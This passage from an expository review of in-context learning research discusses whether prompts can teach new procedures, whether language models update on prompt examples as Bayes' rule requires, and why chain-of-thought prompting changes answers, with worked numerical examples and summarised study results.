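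The script mattered greatly, although the grammars were otherwise the same. GPT-5 did best when the target language used Latin letters, worse with Cyrillic and worse still with Hebrew. With Hebrew vowel marks, it never produced a correct sentence. Petty and colleagues think the models are biased toward character sequences that resemble their training text. So a prompt can specify an output exactly and still fail because pretraining made the required tokens unlikely.

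These languages were new, but pretraining had probably prepared the models to apply such rules, because programmers use the same kind of notation to define programming languages. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports a related weakness. In its task, a model must work out from the prompt how a set of states is arranged, for example along a line, and then use that arrangement in a new problem. Frontier reasoning models generally did better than open-weight ones but did not fully solve the task. Models have improved quickly since these tests, so these failures are weak evidence of a lasting limit.

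### How many tasks a network needs to see

When researchers train small networks on artificial data, they know exactly what is new to the network. Earlier studies, including a 2023 study of regression by Raventós and colleagues, found that a network's ability to handle unseen tasks depends on how varied its training tasks were. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced what changes inside the network. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. Each chain had ten states, and the researchers varied the number of different chains in training.

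Such a network can predict in two ways. Suppose state A has occurred ten times in a sequence, followed six times by B and four times by C. A generalising network counts these transitions and predicts B after A with a probability of about 0.6. A memorising network uses the stored probabilities of the training chain that the sequence most resembles. Memorising needs a shorter prompt and gives better predictions for a chain the network was trained on.

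| Training chains | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorises, and fails on new chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Generalises at first, then memorises if training continues long enough |
| More than about 7,000 | Generalises, and continues to do so |

The lower threshold depends on which forms first during training, the generalising mechanism or memorisation. The generalising mechanism takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, whereas memorising takes longer with more chains. The threshold roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the formation of the generalising mechanism, and rose tenfold when they made memorising easier by telling the network which chain it was reading.

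The upper threshold seems to reflect how many chains the network can store. Its value is less certain because memorising takes longer and longer to appear near the threshold, and the researchers had to extrapolate. A second method gave an estimate of about 5,000. In a simplified model of the memorising mechanism, removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves the stored probabilities cut the threshold by a factor of ten.

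The network used a different circuit for each strategy. To generalise, it used an induction head to look up what had followed the current state earlier in the sequence. To memorise, it encoded every pair of neighbouring states, averaged the codes over the sequence, and used this average to retrieve the right chain. The average works like a task vector. When the researchers replaced it with the average from another chain's sequence, the network's predictions followed the other chain.

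The simplified memorising model also generalised when its vector was large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities and its training included enough chains. A task vector in a language model therefore doesn't prove that the model is only recalling a task from pretraining, and learning new tasks may not be limited to induction heads.

If language models behave similarly, varied pretraining can give them a general method for learning from the prompt, and further training on the same tasks can replace that method with recall. However, the new chains came from the same family as the training chains, so the experiment didn't test whether a prompt could teach these networks a different kind of rule, such as one in which the next state depends on the last two states.

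### Learning a language after training on none

Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, tested a much larger jump. They trained a transformer with 300 million weights on 150 billion bytes of synthetic data that contained no human language. A different random program generated each training sequence. Each program had a few dozen hidden quantities that influenced one another, some changing at every step and others more slowly, and it output one byte per step. Because no program was repeated, the transformer could predict a sequence only by inferring its regularities from the bytes that came before.

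They then gave the network Wikipedia text as a prompt, with the weights frozen. A predictor that assigns equal probability to all 256 byte values needs 8 bits per byte. After a million bytes of context, the network needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on which of six languages the text was in. Part of this range comes from the encoding, which uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Hindi or Chinese character.

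The model learned more than letter frequencies from its prompts. After 8,192 examples of choosing the larger of two three-digit numbers, it chose correctly for 97% of new pairs in which one number was half the other, and for 68% of pairs with a ratio of 14 to 15. Given a sequence that marks which whole numbers are prime, it eventually needed 0.28 bits per number, while a predictor based only on how common primes are would need 0.37. It predicted the binary digits of pi no better than chance.

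This is strong evidence against the narrowest version of the selection view, that a prompt can only retrieve a task from pretraining. No training sequence was in English, but a long enough English prompt made the network good at predicting English.

The result fits the evidence view if the prior is broad. Random noise in the programs gives every possible byte sequence some probability, so the prior doesn't rule out English the way a predictor trained only on coins rules out a strictly alternating sequence. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich describe the network as doing Bayesian inference over possible languages. They also chose the training settings by how well the network transferred to natural language, so some information about real text entered indirectly. And predicting the next byte of an encyclopedia is very different from translating it or answering questions about it.

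### What theorems say a prompt can do

Unlike experiments, theorems can cover every possible prompt. The theorems that show prompts can do the most apply to specially built networks. Petrov and colleagues showed that some transformers can approximate any function in a broad class when given a suitable prefix. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Qiu and colleagues that a prompt can make a suitably constructed transformer emulate any computable function, meaning anything a computer program could work out with enough time and memory.

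The transformer constructed in the second result works like an ordinary computer, where a fixed processor can run any program placed in its memory. The weights act as the processor and the prompt as the program. Such a network could carry out a procedure that nobody had in mind when setting its weights. But the general ability to run programs was already built into the weights, and the theorem doesn't show that training on text produces that ability.

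Yu and colleagues instead study what text prompts can make ordinary transformers do. They define a task as a finite list of questions with their correct answers. A prompt solves the task if the average penalty, −log p(answer | prompt, question), is below a chosen level. The prompt's length may grow at most polynomially with the length of the answers.

Their first result is that deciding whether such a prompt exists is NP-complete, and finding the best one is NP-hard. They prove this by building a transformer for which finding a working prompt amounts to solving a well-known hard puzzle, setting many variables to true or false so that a long list of conditions holds. This holds even for a task with a single question. Most computer scientists believe such problems have no efficient general solution. If so, no method can quickly find the best prompt in every case, though many useful prompts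 may still be easy to find.

The second result is that, for certain sets of questions, no transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers within the chosen penalty. The proof uses two questions whose outputs become more alike as the prompt grows, so a prompt long enough to specify both answers also makes the questions harder to tell apart.

Attention explains why. Suppose an attention head gives every token the same score. A question of 20 tokens then receives half the attention after a 20-token prompt, but only 1% after a prompt of 1,980 tokens. Real heads can favour the question, but their fixed weights limit how strongly. If the prompt is long enough, the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions that have the same length and end in the same token. Yu and colleagues call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon".

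Prompts much shorter than the answer have the opposite problem. They may strongly affect how the answer begins, but their effect on the average penalty per token shrinks toward zero as the answer gets longer. For some transformers and tasks, prompts with a length proportional to the answer's length avoid both problems.

These theorems describe what happens at extreme lengths, and the length required depends on the network. Gemini 1.5 Flash produced usable translations with a grammar book of about 100,000 tokens in its prompt, so the sentences to be translated still affected its output despite the book's length.

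### Why the theorems are compatible

Much of the apparent conflict between the permissive theorems and Yu and colleagues' theorem comes from their different assumptions. The permissive theorems seem to show that prompts can do everything, and Yu and colleagues' theorem seems to show that they can't.

| | Permissive theorems | Yu and colleagues' limit |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Specially constructed | Any transformer of a standard design |
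| Prompt | In several results, tuned vectors | Real tokens, with a limit on length |
| Requirement | Approximate or compute each function in a given class | Keep the penalty below a fixed level for every set of answers, however long |

The counting argument limits text prompts but not tuned vectors. Yu and colleagues' impossibility result depends on letting the answers grow without limit. They prove that if answers have a maximum length, someone who knows the questions in advance can usually build a transformer that a text prompt can steer to any set of answers.

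The hardness result is compatible with all of this, because a prompt can exist even if nobody can find it. So when researchers search for a prompt and fail, as Petrov and colleagues did with counting repeated digits, the right one may still exist.

Yu and colleagues prove that a prompt chosen because it works on a set of examples is guaranteed to work on new ones only if the set is large compared with the prompt's length. With fewer examples, a long prompt could succeed by storing their answers. Researchers who claim that a prompt teaches a procedure therefore have to test the prompt on many new cases.

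The theorems don't establish what a particular pretrained model can learn from a prompt. Those that place few limits on prompting concern networks that weren't trained on text, and the sets of answers that no prompt can get any transformer to produce may be arbitrary lists with no practical use. Mguni and colleagues add a limit that applies even when a model understands the task perfectly. If safety training stops the model from giving a high probability of a medical emergency, no prompt can make its estimate accurate for a patient whose true risk is higher than the model will report.

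### The experiment that would decide

Together, the tests show that a prompt can do more than bring back tasks a model has already encountered. Prompts have taught models new labels, invented grammars and, in one case, the statistics of entire languages. But pretraining had plausibly provided a general method for learning each kind of material, and no experiment has yet clearly shown a prompt supplying the method itself.

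For a decisive test, researchers would need to train a capable language model on data they knew completely. They would remove every trace of one family of procedures from the data before training, then try to teach the model one of the missing procedures with explanations and demonstrations in a prompt. A second model, trained on the full data, would show how well prompts work when the procedure is familiar. Fine-tuning the first model on the same demonstrations would show whether it could learn the procedure at all.

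The choice of procedure would matter most. Arithmetic in base seven might be too easy, because a model could assemble it from ordinary arithmetic and an explanation of when to carry. A model that may write out intermediate steps could build even more procedures from familiar ones. Researchers would therefore need several missing families of procedures, including some that can be built from the model's remaining skills and others that, as far as anyone can tell, cannot. If the model succeeded only with the first group, the result would favour the view that prompts select and recombine existing skills. Success with the second group, on many new cases and without any change to the weights, would be the best evidence so far that a prompt can teach a new procedure.

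## Whether models weigh a prompt as Bayes' rule requires

A model can learn a lot from a prompt and still give too much weight to some parts of it and too little to others. On the evidence view, Bayes' rule determines how far each example should move the output distribution. Researchers have turned this claim into testable predictions about model behavior.

### Three predictions for interchangeable examples

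The predictions apply to examples that are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Flips of a single coin are exchangeable, and so are the patients in a randomised drug trial.

A Bayesian predictor that treats examples as independent draws from the same unknown source makes the same forecast whatever order they come in, as Laplace's rule does for coin flips. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that, conversely, if a predictor treats every order as equally probable, for sequences of any length, its forecasts match those of some Bayesian predictor with a latent quantity such as a coin's bias.

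Bayesian forecasts also don't drift on average when a model conditions on its own samples, which statisticians call the martingale property. Suppose a coin has landed heads twice in ten flips, so Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 3/12, or 0.25. The next flip is then sampled from that forecast and added to the record. A quarter of the time it is a head, and the forecast rises to 4/13, or 0.308. The rest of the time it is a tail, and the forecast falls to 3/13, or 0.231. The average stays at 0.25 × 0.308 + 0.75 × 0.231 = 0.25, as it should, because an invented flip contains no information about the coin. A predictor that moved to 0.40 after a head and stayed at 0.25 after a tail would average 0.29, so its estimate would rise on average without any new evidence.

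The last prediction is that a Bayesian predictor's uncertainty about a coin's bias shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of flips, so four times as many flips halve it. To measure a language model's uncertainty, researchers have the model continue the same sequence of flips many times and compare the share of heads in each continuation. The more these shares vary, the less certain the model is about the bias.

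### The martingale test on language models

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates the practical stakes with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. The company uses a language model to fill in the missing results, then uses the completed data to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model's forecasts drift as it reads the results it has made up, the decision may depend on which patient it fills in first.

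The experiments covered versions of Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although not every model was used in every experiment. A model's drift counted as a violation when it fell outside the range that a Bayesian predictor would produce by chance.

| Data | Examples in the prompt | Samples generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 50 | 25 or 100 | Few violations over 25 flips, except by GPT-4, and more over 100 |
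| Numbers from a bell curve centred on −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Text stating whether patients had a symptom and a disease | 80 | 40 | Violations by both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

GPT-3.5 also departed from the Bayesian reference on bell curves with other settings. In the uncertainty test with a fair coin, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 gained certainty too slowly as the number of flips grew, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the expected rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coins than GPT-3, which would fit with post-training damaging calibration.

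The results for bell curves and patients are stronger evidence than those for 100 coin flips, because a longer continuation gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model that goes wrong on 1% of its samples has a 22% chance of at least one mistake in 25 samples and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues rely mainly on short continuations for this reason.

The researchers knew their examples were exchangeable, but the models had to infer this, and most text isn't exchangeable. A predictor that allows for coins whose bias changes over time would respond to the order of the flips and could still follow Bayes' rule. The experiments therefore count against the claim that models treat such prompts as exchangeable and update correctly, but not against Bayesian inference from some broader, unknown prior. However, if any prior is allowed, every model counts as Bayesian, and calling a model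 Bayesian is as uninformative as saying that a prompt conditions it.

### Drift on ordinary questions

Coin flips are also an unusual use of a language model. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still in the prompt. Its average probabilities shifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. The drift was much smaller when the prompt began with five answers that the model had given independently to the question alone. Fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones reduced the drift further.

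The researchers interpret the levelling off as the model reaching its true belief after a warm-up, but their accuracy figures make this doubtful. On a set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% when they took its answer from a long series without the five starting answers. A series can evidently settle on a stable distribution that is worse than the original. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference.

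*Martingale Score* (2025) extends the idea to reasoning. It compares the confidence a model expresses immediately with its confidence after reasoning at length or reading new evidence, and measures whether the initial confidence predicts the change. If the model were Bayesian, the initial confidence should not predict the change. If confidence tends to rise when it starts at 80% and fall when it starts at 20%, the model is reinforcing its initial answer instead of weighing evidence.

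### How much order matters

Order sensitivity is easier to measure than drift, because it requires only shuffling the demonstrations. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, the largest open one having 27 billion weights, on ten sets of demonstrations per task, each in ten different orders. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points on average when a set was reordered, compared with 2.3 points when it was replaced with a different set. A Bayesian predictor's accuracy could vary between sets, because different examples contain different evidence, but not between orderings of the same set.

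Accuracy tended to vary slightly less in larger models, but OpenAI's GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to the order of examples than to their choice. An order that worked well for one set of mathematics problems was no better than a random order for another. These effects are far smaller than the swing from 54% to 93% that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3, although they compared extreme orders. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the probabilities that leave the top answer the same.

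Training can remove much of this sensitivity to order. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. In one experiment, people repeatedly picked the odd one out of three items, and the order of their earlier choices carried no information about the next. Shuffling those choices hardly changed the models' predictions. In another experiment, each new offer depended on the person's previous answer, so the order was informative, and shuffling did change the predictions.

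### Bayesian on average over orderings

The most direct reply to Falck and colleagues comes from Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference, but they argue that the important question is how much these effects cost. They measure cost as the extra prediction penalty, in bits, compared with a Bayesian predictor. For exchangeable examples, they prove that

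average cost of a single order = cost of the order-averaged prediction + cost of variation between orders

Suppose the ideal Bayesian forecast for heads is 0.5, and a model gives 0.6 when it reads the examples in one order and 0.4 when it reads them in the other. The average of the two forecasts equals the ideal, so it adds no expected log loss. Each forecast on its own adds about 0.03 bits, all of it from the variation between orders.

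The extra loss was small in practice. After 256 coin flips, the log loss of Qwen2.5-7B's forecasts was 0.020 bits above the ideal, and that of the 14-billion-weight version was 0.011 bits above it. For comparison, a perfect forecast of a fair coin has a log loss of one bit per flip. After that many flips, however, almost any rule that counts heads would do well, so the results for short prompts are more informative. After only four flips, the order-averaged forecast of the 7-billion-weight model was still within about 0.011 bits of the Bayesian one.

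Chlon and colleagues also traced the order effects to the signal that transformers receive for each token's position. When they restarted the position count at each demonstration, the variation between orders in a coin-flip task fell by a factor of 21, and the model's loss rose only slightly. In another task, where the first demonstration had a special role, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. The signal that causes arbitrary order effects in one prompt therefore carries necessary information in another.

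On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, averaging Qwen2.5-7B's predictions over 16 orders lowered its loss by only 0.002 and had no clear effect on accuracy. Order sensitivity can therefore do little harm on ordinary tasks. But averaging over all orders makes any predictor insensitive to order, and a user normally gets an answer from just one order. The reply shows that models' predictions can be close to Bayesian forecasts, but it does not overturn the finding that they are incoherent.

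### Older evidence counts for less

A model that gives recent examples more weight fails the order test. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested expected heads too often. Base models typically gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even when the prompt stated a different bias. Including flips in the prompt changed the predictions much more than stating the bias did.

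To see how models update, the researchers gave them 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 flips of one that landed heads 25% of the time. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a fixed coin gives every flip equal weight, so it responds slowly to the switch. The models' predictions responded faster. The rule that best described them multiplies the existing counts of heads and tails by a factor slightly below 1 before adding each new flip. With a factor of 0.9, a flip from ten steps earlier counts about a third as much as the latest one.

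This rule fails the order test but passes the martingale test. In the earlier example, Laplace's rule starts from effective counts of 3 for heads and 9 for tails. With a discount factor of 0.9, a new head moves the forecast to 0.314 and a new tail moves it to 0.229, and the average weighted by the current forecast is still 0.25. So a model could show no drift without treating its examples as exchangeable. Discounting is sensible when a coin's bias can change, as it did in this experiment, so it may reflect a broad prior rather than a faulty update.

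Larger models do not always follow Bayes' rule more closely. In *BayesBench* (2026), models received the results of 100 coin flips one at a time over a long chat and predicted the next flip after each. Their predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 100%.

### Examples as evidence and steering as a change of prior

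A different approach is to write a Bayesian formula and test how well it predicts a model's behaviour. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) did this for demonstrations and activation steering together in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. In one of their tasks, the model labels sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the demonstrations permute the labels. The steering vector points from activations under the usual labels toward activations under the permuted ones.

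Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by a factor for each piece of evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the hypothesis is that the permuted labels apply, the formula is

log-odds = b + γ × N^(1 − α) + a × m

Here b is the prior log-odds, N is the number of demonstrations, and γ sets how much evidence they provide. m is the strength of the steering, and a sets its effect. If every demonstration added the same amount of evidence, α would be zero. The researchers allow α to be larger because earlier studies found that each further demonstration adds less. Steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the demonstrations are, so they interpret it as a change in the prior.

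The table shows the formula's predictions for invented values, with b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5.

| Demonstrations | Probability of the permuted label, no steering | With steering that adds 1 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 36 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 144 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The probability follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1 − α). It rises slowly at first, fastest when it is around 0.5, and slowly again near 1. Steering moves the curve sideways, so in this example the model switches to the permuted labels after 36 demonstrations instead of 64. Near the switch, a small change in the number of demonstrations or the amount of steering can have a large effect on the probability.

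Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to Llama-3.1-8B's average behaviour at some steering strengths, then used them to predict its behaviour at others. Across five sets of yes-or-no questions about attitudes and character, the predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98 on average. On the permuted labels, which took many more demonstrations to learn, the correlation was 0.96. Results on the yes-or-no questions were similar in two other small models and in the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The formula failed under very strong steering, which pushed the answers toward chance. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

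The correlation is impressive, but much of the formula isn't specific to Bayes' rule. Because of how a network turns scores into probabilities, any two influences that add in the scores also add in the log-odds. Bayes' rule would also set α to zero for independent examples, so measuring a positive α shows a departure from the simplest Bayesian model. Calling the constant shift a "prior" is partly a choice of description, since the shift could equally well represent one extra piece of evidence present in every prompt.

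The formula is harder to extend to ordinary text. In *Stories in Space* (2026), Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues had a model rate how happy or sad a story was after each sentence. The ratings changed sensibly with the plot, but they concluded that evidence in free text is difficult to model directly because its strength varies so much with the wording.

### What an instruction is worth in demonstrations

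On the evidence view, an instruction can act as a prior for the demonstrations that follow it. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, calculate how many demonstrations such a prior is worth to an ideal predictor. They use linear regression, where the task is a list of d hidden numbers, w, and each demonstration's output has noise of variance 1. A description supplies a guess at w with a typical error of τ in each number, so the description's precision is c = 1/τ².

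With a reliable description and no demonstrations, the ideal predictor's average squared error is d / c. With t demonstrations and almost no other knowledge of the task, it is d / (t − d − 1). The two are equal when

t = c + d + 1

If a task has five hidden numbers and the description is accurate to within about 0.1 on each, then c = 100 and the error with the description is 5 / 100, or 0.05. Reaching the same error without the description takes 106 demonstrations, because 5 / (106 − 6) is also 0.05.

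Suppose there is a 10% chance that the description belongs to some other task, so the probability p that it is relevant is 0.9. With no demonstrations to check the description against, the predictor does best to hedge by multiplying its guess by 0.9. We scale the squared error to be 1 for each hidden number when the predictor has no information, and we ignore the small inaccuracy of the guess itself. If the description is relevant, hedging produces an error of 0.1², or 0.01. If it is irrelevant, the error is 1 + 0.9², or 1.81, because the wrong guess adds to the original uncertainty. The average error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1.81 = 0.19, which equals 1 − p².

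The description therefore removes 81% of the error. When little else is known, each of the first few demonstrations removes the error in about one of the five directions, so matching the description takes about 0.81 × 5, or four, demonstrations. In general, a description is worth at most about p² × d demonstrations, however precise it is. With the moderately vague prior from Nguyen and colleagues' illustrations, the exact figure is 4.7. A 10% doubt thus reduces the description's worth from about 106 demonstrations to fewer than five.

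Demonstrations can restore most of the value a description loses when it might be wrong, because they show whether it fits the task. After 100 demonstrations, adding such a description helps as much as another 83.5 demonstrations would. A precise description that might be wrong is therefore much more useful with demonstrations than alone.

### Whether language models use a stated prior

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models weigh a description like this. The prompt listed a few numbers from a normal distribution with a known standard deviation of 60, and the model had to predict the next number. A description might say that the distribution's mean was itself drawn from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30. Under Bayes' rule, this description counts as much as (60 / 30)², or four, of the listed numbers. If the prompt lists two numbers that average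 570, the ideal prediction is (4 × 510 + 2 × 570) / 6, or 530. If the description gives a standard deviation of 10 instead, it counts as much as 36 numbers, and the ideal prediction is about 513.

The researchers tested six models. Without reasoning, each of the five whose reasoning could be switched off gained less than a third of the ideal benefit from the more precise description. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B predicted almost as well as the ideal. Claude Haiku 5.5 was noticeably worse when it had only one number to go on, and gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic mistakes.

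The models could have done well just by trusting every description. To check, the researchers stated the precision of an accurate description as 4 instead of 36. The ideal benefit fell from 34.6 demonstrations to 13.7, and the benefit for three of the reasoning models fell to between 11 and 14, so they were using the stated figure. When the prompt gave a 10% chance that the description was wrong, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 again matched the ideal with reasoning. Without reasoning, they gained little more than a predictor that never checks the description against the numbers.

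*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports a similar contrast between models with and without reasoning. One test checks whether a model's probabilities would guarantee a loss if someone used them as betting prices. For example, if a model gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 when exactly one must happen, a bettor would pay 1.10 for two bets that together return 1. In another test, models revise their probabilities for invented types of protein after each simulated measurement. Without reasoning, models generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated exact posteriors and stayed consistent over more than ten measurements. With code, they could also approximate posteriors that have no exact formula.

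These successes are evidence that models can apply Bayes' rule when a prompt supplies the numbers and they can calculate before answering. They are weaker evidence that reading a prompt is itself Bayesian inference, because the same models weighed the same prompts badly when they had to answer immediately, and because ordinary instructions rarely state how precise or reliable they are.

### What would settle the dispute

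A Bayesian formula can describe a model's average behaviour accurately even if the model's answers to individual prompts are incoherent, so the high correlations and the failed coherence tests conflict less than they seem to. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues includes the number of demonstrations but not their order, and they fitted it to averages over 100 random sequences for each setting. Such an average would be 0.5 whether every sequence gave a probability of 0.5 or half gave 0.1 and half gave 0.9. They note that the formula fits averages better than raw data.

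The two sides also set different standards for rejecting the Bayesian account. Falck and colleagues treat a clear violation on exchangeable data as enough. By the same standard, they should accept the account for a model whose forecasts stay within the Bayesian range on all three of their tests. Chlon and colleagues would count only a large and lasting prediction loss as a refutation. The account could fail this test, because their theorem shows that large order effects cannot persist in a model whose average loss is small.

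An experiment that both sides could accept would have to fix the prior and the permitted error in advance. The prompt would state that the examples are interchangeable. Researchers would estimate a model's prior from short prompts, then predict its probabilities for individual longer prompts, in several orders, without letting it write out any reasoning. Some prompts should mix examples that support the permuted labels with examples that contradict them, because Bigelow and colleagues used only examples that agreed. If the predictions for single prompts fell within the permitted error, the objection from incoherence would be much weaker. If the predictions held only after averaging, Bayes' rule would describe well how models respond to prompts in general, but not how a model weighs any particular prompt.

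## Why a prompt that asks for steps changes the answer

Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt has sometimes multiplied the share of questions that a model answers correctly, even though the phrase contains no information about any particular question. It works mainly by changing what the model writes before its answer. That text, called the chain of thought, becomes part of the context on which the answer depends.

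### Reasoning as sampled context

Write z for a chain of thought. The model first samples z, then samples an answer given both the question and z. The probability of an answer is therefore a sum over every chain the model might write:

p(answer | question) = Σ_z p(z | question) × p(answer | question, z)

A request for steps counts as part of the question here. It makes the model more likely to write a chain of reasoning that works through the problem and less likely to write an empty one.

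Suppose a teacher buys 7 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 38. The first step is 7 × 12 = 84 and the second is 84 − 38 = 46. The table uses invented numbers for this problem and for an easier one that needs a single addition.

| Case | First written step is right | Correct answer after a right step | Correct answer after a wrong step | Correct with steps | Correct immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
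| Pens, capable model | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Pens, weak model | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| One addition, capable model | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

In the first row, the sum is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.02, or about 0.86. The weak model does worse with steps because it usually writes a wrong product and then continues from it. With these numbers, steps help only if the first step is right more than about 30% of the time. On the easy problem, writing out the step only adds a chance of error.

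A single response uses only one chain from the sum. Sampling many chains and taking the most common answer comes closer to using all of them. Wrong answers tend to be scattered, so the right answer can be the most common even when fewer than half of the chains reach it. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM on GSM8K from 43.0% to 70.1%.

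By the martingale property, a Bayesian predictor's forecast shouldn't change on average when it conditions on its own samples, so a large gain from writing out steps needs an explanation. The network may be unable to do all the computation in one pass, it may never have learned the direct link between question and answer, or the steps may turn the text into a kind of document in which answers are usually right.

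### The first results

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote out the reasoning in each of eight demonstrations. One starts with 5 tennis balls, adds 2 cans of 3, and writes "5 + 6 = 11" before giving the answer. These demonstrations raised the accuracy of the largest PaLM model, which has 540 billion weights, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K.

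Models with far fewer than about 100 billion weights gained nothing from writing out steps. Their steps were fluent but illogical, and they often did worse than when they answered directly, like the weak model in the table. Writing out steps also helped little or not at all on problems that needed only one step. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of steps that had led a 137-billion-weight model to correct answers and found faulty reasoning in only two. Of 50 chains that ended in wrong answers, 46% were nearly right, with a slip in calculation or a missing step.

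Kojima and colleagues then showed that demonstrations weren't necessary. They appended "Let's think step by step" to the question, let the model write, and fed everything back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". The two stages correspond to the two factors in the sum. The table gives accuracy for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on two sets of school mathematics problems.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
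|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight demonstrations without steps | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight demonstrations with steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Some of the other gains came partly from the prompt's format. In a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, asking for steps raised accuracy from 12.8% to 91.4%. When both prompts ended with the plainer phrase "The answer is", accuracy rose from 53.8% to 87.8%. The arithmetic gains hardly changed with the plainer ending. On everyday common-sense questions, asking for steps lowered accuracy slightly.

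### What the request adds for later models

The gains were much smaller in later measurements. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports that, across all its models combined, chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy by at most 2.78% on any benchmark, which was not statistically significant.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked eight models 198 doctoral-level science questions, 25 times each. For five models without built-in reasoning, asking for steps improved average accuracy by as much as 13.5% over asking for a direct answer. Accuracy rose 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, which reason before every answer, and fell 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These three models took 20% to 80% longer to respond when asked for steps. Asking for steps also made some models less consistent.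 Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 17.2% fewer questions correctly on all 25 attempts, which fits the idea that each written step is another chance to make a mistake on an easy question.

Many models now write out steps unasked, so a small gain from asking for them doesn't mean that the steps have stopped mattering. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compared answers written with steps to two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working. For a forced answer, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens. Even under the strictest request for a direct answer, 29 open-weight models wrote more than 16 tokens about a third of the time.

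Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode switched off, was the most accurate of the 36 models tested. On competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, asking it for steps improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over asking for only the answer, and by 16.0 points over forcing it to answer without steps. When asked for only the answer, it still wrote at length 79% of the time. If those long responses already had the benefit of reasoning, asking for steps could help only with the other 21%. The expected gain would then be 21% of 16.0, or 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7.

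The forced comparison may exaggerate the value of steps, since starting a model's reply and cutting it short can disrupt the model in other ways. Steps also added little on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages supplied in the prompt, where the median gain across models was 0.7 points. Asking for steps therefore adds little for most current models, but writing them still appears to help a lot on mathematics.

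### More serial computation

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of operations one after another before it produces a token. Writing out intermediate steps lets it carry out more of them before it answers, because each new token enters the network again at the first layer and the next pass can build on it.

Writing out steps could help a model track five cups through a long series of swaps, because each arrangement depends on the one before. If the model writes down the arrangement after every swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time. If it answers immediately, it has to work through the entire series within its layers.

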